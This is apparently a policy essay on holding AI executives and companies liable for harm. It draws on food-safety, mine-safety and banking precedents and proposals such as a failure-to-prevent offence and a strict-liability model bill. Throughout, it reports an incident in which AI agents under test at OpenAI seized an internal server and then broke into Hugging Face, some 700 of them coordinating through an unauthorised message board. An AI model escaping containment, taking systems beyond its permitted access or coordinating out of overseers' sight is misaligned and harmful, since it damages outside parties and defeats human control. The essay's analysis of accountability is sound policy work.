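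Under a similar rule for AI, an OpenAI executive would have a weak defence in arguing that nobody can predict what an agent will do, because someone at the company had the power to keep the tests stopped after agents took control of an internal server on 5 July. It would be harder to decide whether a particular executive had that power, and whether she should have received the warnings that reached staff in May and June. But the doctrine applies only where a legislature has created an offence. Congress had banned the shipment of contaminated food, and there is no comparable ban on letting an AI agent escape from a test.

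Supplements come under the same food and drug statute, so Tsetis ran Nutrafol under this doctrine. He says personal liability made him ensure that problems reached him early, as one would expect when ignorance was not a defence. But for AI he mostly wants to sanction leaders who know of serious risks. That rule is weaker than the one he worked under, and it would give executives a reason to avoid finding out about risks.

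### Three months for contaminated eggs

Unlike Dotterweich and Park, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter were sent to prison. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors acknowledged that they had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated, but the judge sentenced each man to three months in prison, out of a maximum of one year, and fined him $100,000.

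The men argued on appeal that it was unconstitutional to imprison someone for an offence that required no guilty knowledge. Business groups supported them and noted in their brief that the Supreme Court had never approved a prison sentence based on strict liability, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*. But one lower court had upheld a three-month sentence for a company president over adulterated eggs in 1943, and another had upheld nine months for an executive in 2011.

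In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), two of three Eighth Circuit judges upheld the sentences because the DeCosters had been negligent. The company's hens and barns had tested positive for salmonella increasingly often since 2006, yet the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents, and manure piled to the rafters. Employees had bribed a government inspector to release substandard eggs. One of the two judges wrote separately that, under the Park rule, an officer can go to prison for what a subordinate did only if the officer was negligent.

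The third judge thought nobody should go to prison without a guilty mind. He noted that Dotterweich had received only fines and probation, and that Park's fines came to $250. He also argued that salmonella is a hazard of any large egg business.

The case is a poor example of punishing the innocent, since the two men had been warned for years and their workplace was filthy. It doesn't settle what should happen to a careful executive whose staff hid a problem from her. She should be acquitted under the negligence reading.

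The doctrine can also lead to a ban. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers to misbranding the drug. The US health department then excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years, which made them nearly unemployable in the drug industry. In 2012 an appeals court ruled that the department could impose such a ban but had to justify its length. For a wealthy executive, a ban like this probably matters more than any fine a court would impose for the same offence.

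### When prosecutors must prove recklessness

Don Blankenship was chief executive of Massey Energy when a methane explosion killed 29 miners at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia on 5 April 2010. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Appeals Court Upholds Don Blankenships Conviction* (2017). The jury acquitted him of the more serious charges. He received a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, both the maximum for the offence according to Maryland Appellate Blog's *Fourth Circuit delves into the conundrum of willfulness* (2017).

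Prosecutors had to prove more about his state of mind than in Park's case. They presented evidence that he knew of many safety violations at the mine, ignored them and cut its safety staff, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Criminal Conviction For “Reckless Disregard” of Mine Safety Laws*. The appeals court held that someone who shows reckless disregard for safety rules, or plain indifference to them, violates them wilfully. Executives who avoid bad news can therefore be guilty without meaning to break the rules, if they don't care whether their company is breaking them.

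Blankenship's case was unusually well documented. Massey had received numerous notices of safety violations, so the jury could see what the company had been told. An AI company has no inspectors sending it notices, and the best evidence of what its leaders knew will often be in its own messages. Even with the notices, convicting Blankenship took more than five years, and the conviction was for conspiring to break safety rules, not for killing anyone. Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021) adds that the government gave him documents after the trial that it should have produced beforehand, but the appeals court let the conviction stand.

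Advocates of personal punishment want penalties that are both severe and easy to impose, but US courts are reluctant to allow that combination. Slabe points out that the Supreme Court has largely limited strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and presumes that prosecutors must prove fault when the penalty and stigma are severe. If prosecutors must prove fault, fewer executives will be convicted, and the chance of punishment in the invented example falls below 5 per cent.

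Under Australian workplace manslaughter laws, officers can be imprisoned for up to 25 years for negligence. Employers also face fines in the tens of millions, according to Slabe. Negligence is harder to prove than it sounds. In Victoria, prosecutors must prove that the conduct fell far short of what a reasonable person would have done and created a high risk of death or serious injury.

The first conviction in Victoria, in 2024, was of a small stonemasonry company whose only director had been driving the forklift that killed a worker. The court fined the company A$1.3 million and gave the director a community sentence. Proving what a man did while driving a forklift is much easier than proving what the head of a large company should have known about a test. Laws like this may therefore mostly punish the owners of small firms, although South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act is aimed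 at chief executives and several AI bills would also make leaders liable to prison.

### Caution, recruitment and hindsight

An executive who might go to prison over the release of an AI model, and who receives only a small part of its benefits, has a reason to delay the release even when that is the wrong decision. If the model would help doctors find cancers earlier, the delay harms patients, but nobody will prosecute her for it. Slabe worries about this effect under strict criminal liability. He argues that because AI has so many good uses, a rule that convicts careful companies along with careless ones would deter work that people want.

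Tsetis replies that personal liability made him willing to slow down or say no, and that Nutrafol grew into a multibillion-dollar business anyway. One founder's account of a supplement company is fairly weak evidence about AI. A negligence standard deals with much of the problem, provided executives can tell in advance what counts as reasonable care. A food executive knows he has to keep rats out of the warehouse, but AI developers have no settled standard for testing an agent safely, so an executive could do everything her competitors do and still not know whether a court would consider it reasonable care.

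The risk of prison might also lead good candidates to turn down the job. A careful engineer with other offers may refuse it, and the company may then hire someone who worries less. This seems unlikely to be a serious problem when hiring chief executives, since the rewards are so large. It is a bigger problem when hiring a head of safety, who could share the blame for a release without sharing the founder's gains and may have had no power to stop it. The powerlessness defence would protect her in principle, but she may not want to rely on it. A statute could avoid much of this problem by covering only people with the authority to cancel a release.

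Hindsight is harder to deal with, because after a disaster everyone knows which warning mattered. A juror who knows about the Hugging Face break-in will struggle to see OpenAI's alert of 27 June as the on-call staff did. The DeCosters could make a similar complaint, since the eggs they tested in April 2009 were clean and no rule required them to test more until July 2010.

A court can reduce this bias by considering only the information the executive had at the time. Legislators could go further and make the dangerous decision an offence whether or not it causes harm, as they do with drunk driving. Her sentence would then depend less on luck. But someone would have to find out about reckless releases that caused no harm, and companies have little reason to reveal them without inspections.

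### Who pays the fine

The executive may not have to pay the fine himself. Many companies indemnify their leaders, promising to repay what a lawsuit or prosecution costs them, and also buy directors' and officers' insurance. In the invented example, if the company refunds the $2 billion fine, the executive bears $20 million of it as a 1 per cent shareholder. With a 5 per cent chance of the fine, his expected loss is only $1 million, so the early release is again worth it to him.

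Companies and insurers can legally cover some of these costs but not others. Delaware's rules matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic because both are Delaware companies. The table compares Delaware's rules with the UK's.

| Cost to the leader | Can a Delaware company repay it? | Can a UK company repay it? | Can insurance cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal defence | Yes, even in advance, if she promises to return the money should she turn out not to qualify | Yes, but she must return it if a court convicts her | Usually |
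| Damages owed to outsiders | Yes, if she acted in good faith and in what she reasonably thought was the company's interest | Yes, in most cases | Usually, except for deliberate wrongdoing |
| Damages owed to the company | Generally not | No | Usually, except for deliberate wrongdoing |
| Criminal fine | Yes, if she also had no reasonable cause to think her conduct was unlawful | No | Rarely: most policies exclude fines, and many legal systems forbid such cover |
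| Ban or prison | No | No | No, though it may cover the cost of fighting the case |

Local rules can further limit what insurance covers. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, bars insurers from paying for losses that the insured person caused wilfully, but lets them pay for losses caused by negligence.

Legislators and regulators can also stop a particular penalty from being passed on. US law on foreign bribery forbids companies to pay fines imposed on their officers. The Securities and Exchange Commission's clawback rule forbids listed companies to compensate executives for the bonuses they have to return. Britain's financial regulator bars firms from paying the fines it imposes on their staff, and bars anyone from insuring against them. Victoria and New South Wales have banned insurance against fines for breaking their workplace safety laws.

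Without a ban on repayment, Delaware's rule on criminal fines would undermine a strict liability offence for AI executives. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an officer who acted in good faith and had no idea that anything was wrong, and a Delaware company may repay that officer's fine. A reckless officer would probably have to pay her own. The fines that are easiest to impose are therefore also the easiest to pass on to shareholders. Even with a ban, the board could raise an executive's salary in advance to make up for the risk.

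## Naming the responsible person in advance

John Park and Don Blankenship could both dispute in court what the head of a large company was supposed to do about one warehouse or one mine. British bank regulators try to settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. They make each firm assign its important duties to named senior managers, and they can sanction a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to carry out their duties. Supporters argue that inquiries after a disaster often find no culprit because nobody had been assigned the neglected duty, so every manager can say, sometimes truthfully, that it belonged to a committee or to someone else.

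Under this approach, a manager who did her job well keeps it after a disaster, though she might lose it if she were held responsible just because of her position. But she can't avoid sanctions by saying that nobody told her about the problem, since a competent manager would have made sure that somebody did. The fault standard is close to negligence, except that she has accepted in writing beforehand what she is responsible for.

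### How the British rules work

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, and wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The rules have covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave.

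A firm needs a regulator's approval before anyone takes one of its top posts, such as chief executive, head of finance or head of operations. The regulator checks that the candidate is honest and competent. It can approve a candidate for a limited time or on conditions, though regulators have used these powers much less than they expected to.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the duties she answers for. Some duties come with the post. The head of finance, for example, always answers for the firm's financial resources. The regulators also publish a list of other duties, such as overseeing outsourcing, and the firm must assign each one to a senior manager. A responsibilities map sets out the whole firm's management arrangements in one document, so that a regulator can see if a duty has no owner.

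The regulator can act against a manager under the "duty of responsibility" if three conditions are met, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The firm must have broken a regulatory requirement, the manager must have been responsible for the activity in which it did so, and she must have failed to take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

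The regulator has to prove all of this. In 2013 Parliament decided that the manager would have to prove she took reasonable steps, but the government abandoned that idea in October 2015. Commentators had warned that banks would struggle to fill senior posts, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. The Bank of England's deputy governor said the change made little difference to the substance of the rules. The burden of proof probably matters most when records are poor. A manager who has to prove her case has a strong reason to keep records, because missing ones count against her, but they can help her avoid a penalty when the regulator has to prove its case.

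### A bank's computer failure

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, was moving off the computer systems of its former parent, Lloyds. It hired SABIS, the technology subsidiaries of its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, to build and run a replacement. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had run the Spanish subsidiary before he joined the bank. His statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the move, and he was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

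TSB switched IT systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not resolve it until December.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains what Abarca should have done differently. On 5 April SABIS had sent TSB a letter saying it was confident that the new system would be ready. Parts of the letter described what SABIS expected to happen rather than what it had finished. The letter also relied on assurances from SABIS's suppliers, some of which came with caveats. Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had questioned these assurances, nor had he made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with earlier, smaller moves to the new system. The board never received the letter, and in the memo recommending the switch Abarca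 wrote a single paragraph saying that he was satisfied with the confirmation.

The PRA concluded that this fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his post. It did not find that he had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly, and he had been instrumental in postponing the switch planned for November 2017. It set his fine at £116,600, 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. TSB paid the PRA £18.9 million.

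The written duties made it clear whose job it was to check on SABIS, as their supporters hope such duties will. Under a recklessness standard, the executive would probably have faced no sanction. But the fine came five years after the failure and was only about a tenth of his annual income. In China, the minimum fine for the head of a firm after a fatal accident is 40 per cent of annual income.

### Ten years of results

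In its 2020 evaluation, the Prudential Regulation Authority reported that about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed thought the rules were having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Among the senior managers who took part, 94 per cent had seen positive changes. However, the firms were assessing their own behaviour for the regulator that approves their managers. This is a more serious problem than the one Reid raises in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, that the survey covered less than 10 per cent of the 1,500 financial institutions under the rules, because a well-chosen sample of that size can be reliable. The FCA's 2019 review of banks had a similar weakness because it relied on interviews that the FCA did not check against documents, according to Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report*.

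The PRA also interviewed its own supervisors and examined regulatory data. It found that supervisors were using the rules to clarify who was responsible for new risks, which is a more concrete benefit than a general improvement in behaviour. It also found that firms were cutting executives' pay awards after things went wrong, but it could not tell whether the new rules had caused any of these cuts. None of this evidence shows whether the rules have led to fewer serious failures at banks.

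Regulators have punished few people. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Mondaq's *The King's Speech* reports that by May 2026 there had been no case under the duty of responsibility. The PRA fined Abarca under a separate conduct rule with a very similar test. In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Because Staley did this himself, the case would have been easy to bring without a map of duties.

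The lack of cases could mean that the rules work by prevention, as supporters can argue, but it could equally mean that managers have learnt that the threat is weak. The PRA describes the rules as led more by supervision than by enforcement, which fits the supporters' explanation. But managers will find it hard to keep believing for decades that they might be sanctioned if it never happens to anyone.

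The government now wants to halve the burden of the rules. After consultations in July 2025, the regulators made modest changes in April 2026, such as giving firms up to six months to report changes to their statements and maps. In October 2026 they proposed much larger changes, which depend on a bill before Parliament and would take effect in late 2027. According to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), firms could fill some senior posts, such as head of internal audit, by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. They would still have to keep statements and maps but would no longer routinely submit them. The duty of responsibility would remain. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that some lawyers fear firms will appoint worse people.

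### Signatures and deferred pay

American law uses a simpler version of the same idea for company accounts. After the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify with each quarterly and annual report that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certification faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if she does so wilfully.

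An AI law could require a similar signature before each release, certifying that the safety tests were complete and that the company had disclosed the results. But a signature is only as reliable as the checks behind it, as Abarca's paragraph about SABIS shows. It is also hard to prove that the signer knew the certification was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged with false certification, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. A duty to evaluate the controls is probably more useful than the threat of prison for lying about them, because an executive can breach that duty without knowing that anything is wrong.

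Deferred pay lets a bank penalise senior managers without a prosecutor. British banks must hold back part of these managers' bonuses, and in October 2025 regulators shortened the deferral period to about four years. If a serious failure of risk management comes to light, the bank can cancel bonuses it has not yet paid and claw back some of those it has. Cancelling is much easier because the bank still has the money.

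The amount held back has to be large. In the invented example of the early release, an executive stood to gain $100 million, and there was a 30 per cent chance that a regulator would fine the company. Suppose the board cancels his deferred shares whenever the regulator imposes such a fine. If he can lose only the $100 million, he still expects to gain $70 million, so he releases the model early. He would expect to lose money by doing so only if he could also lose more than about $233 million in shares from earlier years, nearly half of the $500 million he owned. That is a lot to hold back, but far more realistic than a $2 billion fine. The board can't cancel a founder's original shares, since they usually aren't deferred pay.

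Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024, requires them to assign responsibilities to named senior executives and defer at least 40 per cent of those executives' variable pay for four years. Regulators can disqualify an executive who breaches her duties. This may be a better model for AI than the British one, because it relies less on fines that an AI executive could easily afford.

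### A specimen map for an AI developer

The table illustrates how a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) might divide its safety duties. No company or regulator has adopted this division.

| Duty | Named owner | Reasonable steps might include |
|---|---|---|
| Security of training and testing | Head of research | Keep models away from systems outside the test; stop similar tests after an escape; personally approve any restart |
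| Release approval | Head of product | Read the safety team's findings; answer its objections in writing; delay the release if important tests are unfinished |
| Incident reporting | Head of security | Make sure that alerts reach executives; find out who was affected; notify them and the authorities by a deadline |
| Data | Head of data | Know what personal and confidential data the company holds; limit which staff and agents can use passwords; delete data taken without permission |
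| Anything without another owner | Chief executive | Look for gaps between the other duties; give each owner enough staff and the power to say no |

The restart of OpenAI's cyber tests in July, soon after agents had taken control of an internal server, shows how the first row would work. If the head of research had approved that restart without asking how the agents had done it, a regulator would have a strong case against her. If nobody had told her about the server, the regulator would ask whether she had required staff to report such incidents. She would have a good defence if she had set a clear reporting rule and tested that it worked, but one employee had broken it. Either way, the regulator would not need to prove that she knew of the danger.

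The third row would apply to OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach in Australia. If a responsible person had been named in advance, the Australian committee would at least have known whom to ask about the delay. US privacy regulators have already set a precedent on data by issuing orders that bind a named executive.

A map would not be enough without a law requiring companies to contain their models during tests. The British duty of responsibility, like the American doctrine used against Park, applies only when a firm has broken an underlying rule.

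### What AI companies have promised

The main commitment so far is the accord that six chief executives signed with President Trump at the White House in September 2026. The signatories were Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Tsetis, they committed their companies to internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. AP reports that the accord is voluntary.

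Chief executives signed the accord, but the reported commitments belong to their companies, and nobody faces a legal penalty for breaking them. If an audit went badly, the public would know which chief executive had signed but not which executive was supposed to fix the problem. The British commission found that responsibility tends to disappear in committees, so board-level oversight could make that executive harder to identify. A company could easily avoid this by naming an executive who must report to the committee.

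The companies' own safety frameworks are somewhat more specific. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company follows its safety policy, and co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the post in 2024. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations on dangerous capabilities, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Neither company's 2025 policy set a penalty for an executive who ignored it. Anthropic's approach is closer to the British one because it gives one person an identifiable duty, but the company wrote that duty itself and can change it.

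The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a responsibilities map. Companies that sign it agree to define who is responsible for managing the most serious risks at each level of the organisation, including which executives are responsible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. Fines under the AI Act apply to the company, so an executive who neglects a risk assigned to her faces no personal penalty from the EU.

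Proposals to extend the British rules to AI have mostly concerned banks that use it. In 2022 the regulators asked whether banks should give a senior manager specific responsibility for AI, and most respondents thought the existing duties were enough. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to explain what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. The October proposals would keep prior approval for heads of operations because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents. In the US, AP's December 2026 list of leading proposals in Congress includes safety standards and mandatory incident reports, but not assigning duties to named executives.

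If the rules cover only banks, the wrong person could be held responsible. A bank's head of operations who relied too readily on an AI company's assurances, as Abarca relied on those of SABIS, could be fined when the model failed, while the executive who gave the assurances would not be covered.

### Paperwork, fall guys and vague duties

Financial firms complain most about the paperwork. The FCA estimates that the rules cost them £434.5 million a year and that its proposals would cut this by about 53 per cent, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The largest saving, £133 million, would come from abolishing certification, which requires firms to check every year that some 139,000 less senior people are fit for their jobs. An AI law could leave out certification. If it covered a dozen executives at each of the six companies that signed the accord,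 the regulator would have to approve 72 people.

UK Finance's *SMCR* summarises a survey by the banking trade body that raised a different worry, that managers concentrate on recording their decisions at the expense of the firm's wider culture. Some of this record-keeping is useful, since a record of who approved a release is what investigators lack after an accident. But a manager can fill a file with memos to protect herself while the tests stay as weak as before. Regulators could discourage this by checking whether she acted on the information in the memos.

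Companies might also give the duties most likely to bring sanctions to someone expendable. Abarca was senior, but he was not the most powerful person at TSB, and the regulators announced no fine for the chief executive, who left in September 2018. An AI company could make its head of safety responsible for releases while the founder makes the real decision. Prior approval helps because a regulator can reject a person who lacks the authority to do the job. The last row of the specimen map would also help, because a chief executive who gave someone a duty without the power to carry it out would have failed in her own duty.

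The hardest objection to answer is that the duties are too vague to judge anyone against. Mondaq's *Relief For Senior Managers?* explains that the legal test is objective and compares a manager's conduct with what a reasonable person in that position would have done. In banking, regulators can compare a manager with many others who have done the same job, and they had detailed outsourcing rules to judge Abarca against. AI companies have no such standard yet, and a practice that seemed reasonable in May 2026 may have looked careless by August.

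Even in banking, some roles are poorly defined. Abarca held a post in a category called "other overall responsibility". The regulators now think firms have overused this category as a catch-all, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026). The FCA proposes to abolish it.

A regulator could begin with the few AI duties that are easy to judge, such as passing an alert to a named executive within a day, or getting her signature before a test restarts after an escape. It could add duties that are harder to judge as companies agree on how to test agents safely. In the meantime, it could hold executives to their company's own published safety framework. This would tempt companies to promise less, so the regulator would need the power to reject a framework that was too weak.

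## Penalising the company instead

Penalising the company is one answer to the risk that it will give a duty carrying personal liability to someone expendable. Supporters of this approach, known as entity liability, would make the company pay and let its managers deal with individual employees. The company profited from the breach and has more money for victims than any employee. It also holds the messages and records that show who did what, so its managers know best whom to retrain, demote or dismiss. Prosecutors and politicians know much less, and under public pressure they may blame whoever is most visible. Most existing AI statutes fine only companies.

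Supporters of penalising the company can point to the death of Elaine Herzberg. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed her as she crossed a road. Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which quickly settled with her family. They did charge Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to sit behind the wheel and watch the car drive. She had apparently been looking down. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) points out that people who monitor self-driving cars predictably lose concentration. It also quotes an Uber insider who complained that colleagues blamed Herzberg and Vasquez, and that nobody said the company should change. A penalty on Uber would have fallen on the organisation that designed both the car and Vasquez's job.

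### What a company can do to its own staff

A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a strong incentive to discipline careless staff, but the penalties it can impose are limited. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) analysed this limit with an economic model in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. In the model, the company can observe whether an accident happens but not how careful an employee is, and its harshest penalty after an accident is to withhold her pay.

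Suppose an accident does $500,000 of harm. The chance of one in a given year is 4 per cent if the employee is careless and 1 per cent if she is careful, and being careful costs her the equivalent of $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000. But she earns only about $32,000, and care lowers her chance of losing that by three percentage points. That reduction is worth about $970 to her, less than the $2,000 of effort, so she isn't careful. The company would threaten her with a larger loss if it could.

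The employee would take care only if an accident cost her at least $66,667, because 3 per cent of that is $2,000. If her employer can't recover that much from her, the state can make up the difference with a fine, provided it can reach savings that the employer can't. Polinsky and Shavell think it often can, because someone who may go to jail for not paying a fine will borrow from relatives to pay it, whereas an employer who sues her has to find her assets first. Their example uses a fine of $100,000, though $34,000 would be enough.

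The fine also benefits the company. It has to pay her about $1,000 a year more to accept the risk, but because she now takes care, its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would also subtract her fine from what the company owes, reducing its cost to $37,000. Otherwise the company would pay for more harm than it had done, and its prices would be too high.

One recommendation is to hold the company strictly liable and the employee liable only for negligence. An employee who can avoid the penalty entirely by meeting a standard of care has a stronger reason to meet it than one whom the state punishes after every accident. Prison then works mostly as a threat, because employees who meet the standard aren't imprisoned. The argument is weaker if courts make mistakes, since careful employees may then waste effort on protecting themselves or avoid useful work.

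The case for personal sanctions in this model depends on how far the harm exceeds what one person can lose. Polinsky and Shavell thought even top executives were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies. Founders of AI companies can be worth far more, but their products could also do far more harm.

The model assumes that somebody above the employee wants her to be careful and can punish her if she isn't, so it fits a head of product much better than a founder. If a board can't make a chief executive's dismissal last, as happened with Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023, making the company liable will do little to change the executive's behaviour unless he owns enough of the company to feel the loss. Public sanctions are therefore probably most useful for the most senior executives, because a company's own discipline is weakest at that level.

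### The problem of many hands

A company also has to work out which employees to discipline. Polinsky and Shavell note that an employee on a team may expect to escape blame because nobody can separate her part from everyone else's. Business ethicists call this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a bad outcome but no single contribution is enough to make anyone responsible for it.

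The problem can protect the company as well as its staff. In US law, a company is usually liable for what an employee does within the scope of her job and at least partly for the company's benefit, a rule called respondeat superior. Diamantis points out that a large company can divide up a task so that no employee does anything wrong, although their combined actions amount to misconduct. A court then has no employee's wrongdoing to attribute to the company.

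AI agents make this worse because no human performs the harmful act. In the Park case, employees at least stored food in a warehouse that had rats. In July 2026, software broke into Hugging Face. According to Slabe, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. It would be very hard to argue that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

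When a customer uses an agent, even more people are involved. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent may act on instructions from its developer and its user, and on material from websites and other agents. The developer and the user may both say they could not have predicted the result. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm caused by a machine that nobody controls well enough to be blamed.

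This gap is easy to exaggerate. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but given the earlier warnings, a court could still ask whether staff set up and supervised the tests carelessly. It could not, however, find that a human committed the break-in.

### Three ways to make the company answer

One solution is to treat an AI system's acts as the company's own. Diamantis would do this when the company substantially controls the system and substantially benefits from it. The signs of control include designing the system, monitoring it, and being able to change it or shut it down. Uber met all of these tests for its cars. He argues that current law rewards companies for replacing people with software, since they may escape liability by doing so.

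Prosecutors would still have to show that the company was at fault. Diamantis (2019) suggests attributing to the company the state of mind it would have had if human employees had done the same things. If staff had probed an internal network in June, seized a server in July and then broken into another company, few jurors would believe it was an accident.

Slabe's two main objections are that attribution ignores how good the company's safeguards were, and that inferring a state of mind requires a pattern of behaviour that may be difficult to prove. The first is only partly fair, because in *Algorithms Acting Badly* Diamantis attributes only the act to the company, and he discusses tests of fault that could take safeguards into account. It applies more strongly to his *Employed Algorithms* (2022), where the company is liable as if the system were a human employee. Diamantis has not settled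 the matter himself. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he set out criteria for any such rule and found that most available versions failed them.

Slabe would instead create a crime of failing to prevent harm. His model is a 2023 British law under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a statutory threshold. Using a system internally would count as deployment, so the offence would cover tests like OpenAI's. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

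Slabe's proposal, which he calls a negligence offence with the burden reversed, puts the burden of proof on the company because it has the evidence. Outsiders can't easily work out why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, but OpenAI would have to explain the decision to avoid conviction. The weakness is that the lack of a settled standard for testing agents would then count against the company, which might make it more careful or lead it to abandon useful work.

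The offence may not need to be criminal. Open Casebook observes that a company can't go to prison, so a criminal fine deters it no more than civil damages of the same size, although criminal procedure may help investigators. Slabe replies that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction condemns the company and lets a court order it to withdraw a model or run a supervised compliance programme. *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) also argues that a company has an identity in the community separate from its owners and staff, and that civil liability can't express the same blame as a conviction.

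Strict liability would end the argument about precautions, because a company would owe damages however careful it had been. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which already carry strict liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think courts could conceivably add AI to this category but are usually reluctant to expand it. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo also predicted that courts would be reluctant, at least for AI that judges consider socially useful.

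Legislators could settle by statute whether the company is liable. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for US states, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A victim could claim the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Developers could not argue in their defence that the model acted autonomously. Businesses that merely use the model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to them.

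| | Diamantis | Slabe | Tsalidis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Civil or criminal | Criminal | Civil |
| What the accuser must prove | That the company controlled and benefited from the system, plus whatever fault the law requires | That a system the company developed and deployed caused harm above a threshold | That the developer's model caused catastrophic harm |
| Would precautions help the company? | It depends on the test of fault | Yes, if it proves they were reasonable | No |
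| The July breach | The break-in would count as OpenAI's act, but fault would remain in dispute | OpenAI would have to defend its safeguards, if the harm met the threshold | No case, because the harm was too small |

Legislators could adopt both Slabe's design and the model bill. Slabe's design best suits near misses like the July breach, provided legislators set the threshold low enough. The model bill would do much more for the victims of a disaster, who shouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory.

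The model bill may also expose individuals to more liability than it first appears to. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day managerial authority over training or release. It excludes passive investors and board members without such authority, which suggests that a hands-on founder could be included. The founder might then owe billions in damages without having been at fault, which is far more than John Park's $250 fine and the opposite of what Polinsky and Shavell recommend for individuals. If the drafters want only companies to pay, they should state that in the bill.

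### Where company penalties fall short

Companies can come to treat fines as a running cost. In 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to PG&E, a California utility, exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety rules, and in 2017 a judge fined it $3 million and put it on five years' probation with an outside monitor. While it was still on probation, one of its power lines started the 2018 Camp Fire. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million. Prosecutors charged no executives over either disaster.

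PG&E's fines were tiny for a company of its size, so its case doesn't show that large fines fail. Polinsky and Shavell would set the penalty by dividing the harm by the chance of being held liable. If a company has a one in four chance of having to pay for $500,000 of harm, it should owe $2 million when it is held liable. But PG&E also faced enormous claims from fire victims, which drove it into bankruptcy in 2019, and the prospect of such claims had not made it safe either. Its case also counts against Slabe's hope that supervised compliance will reform a convicted company.

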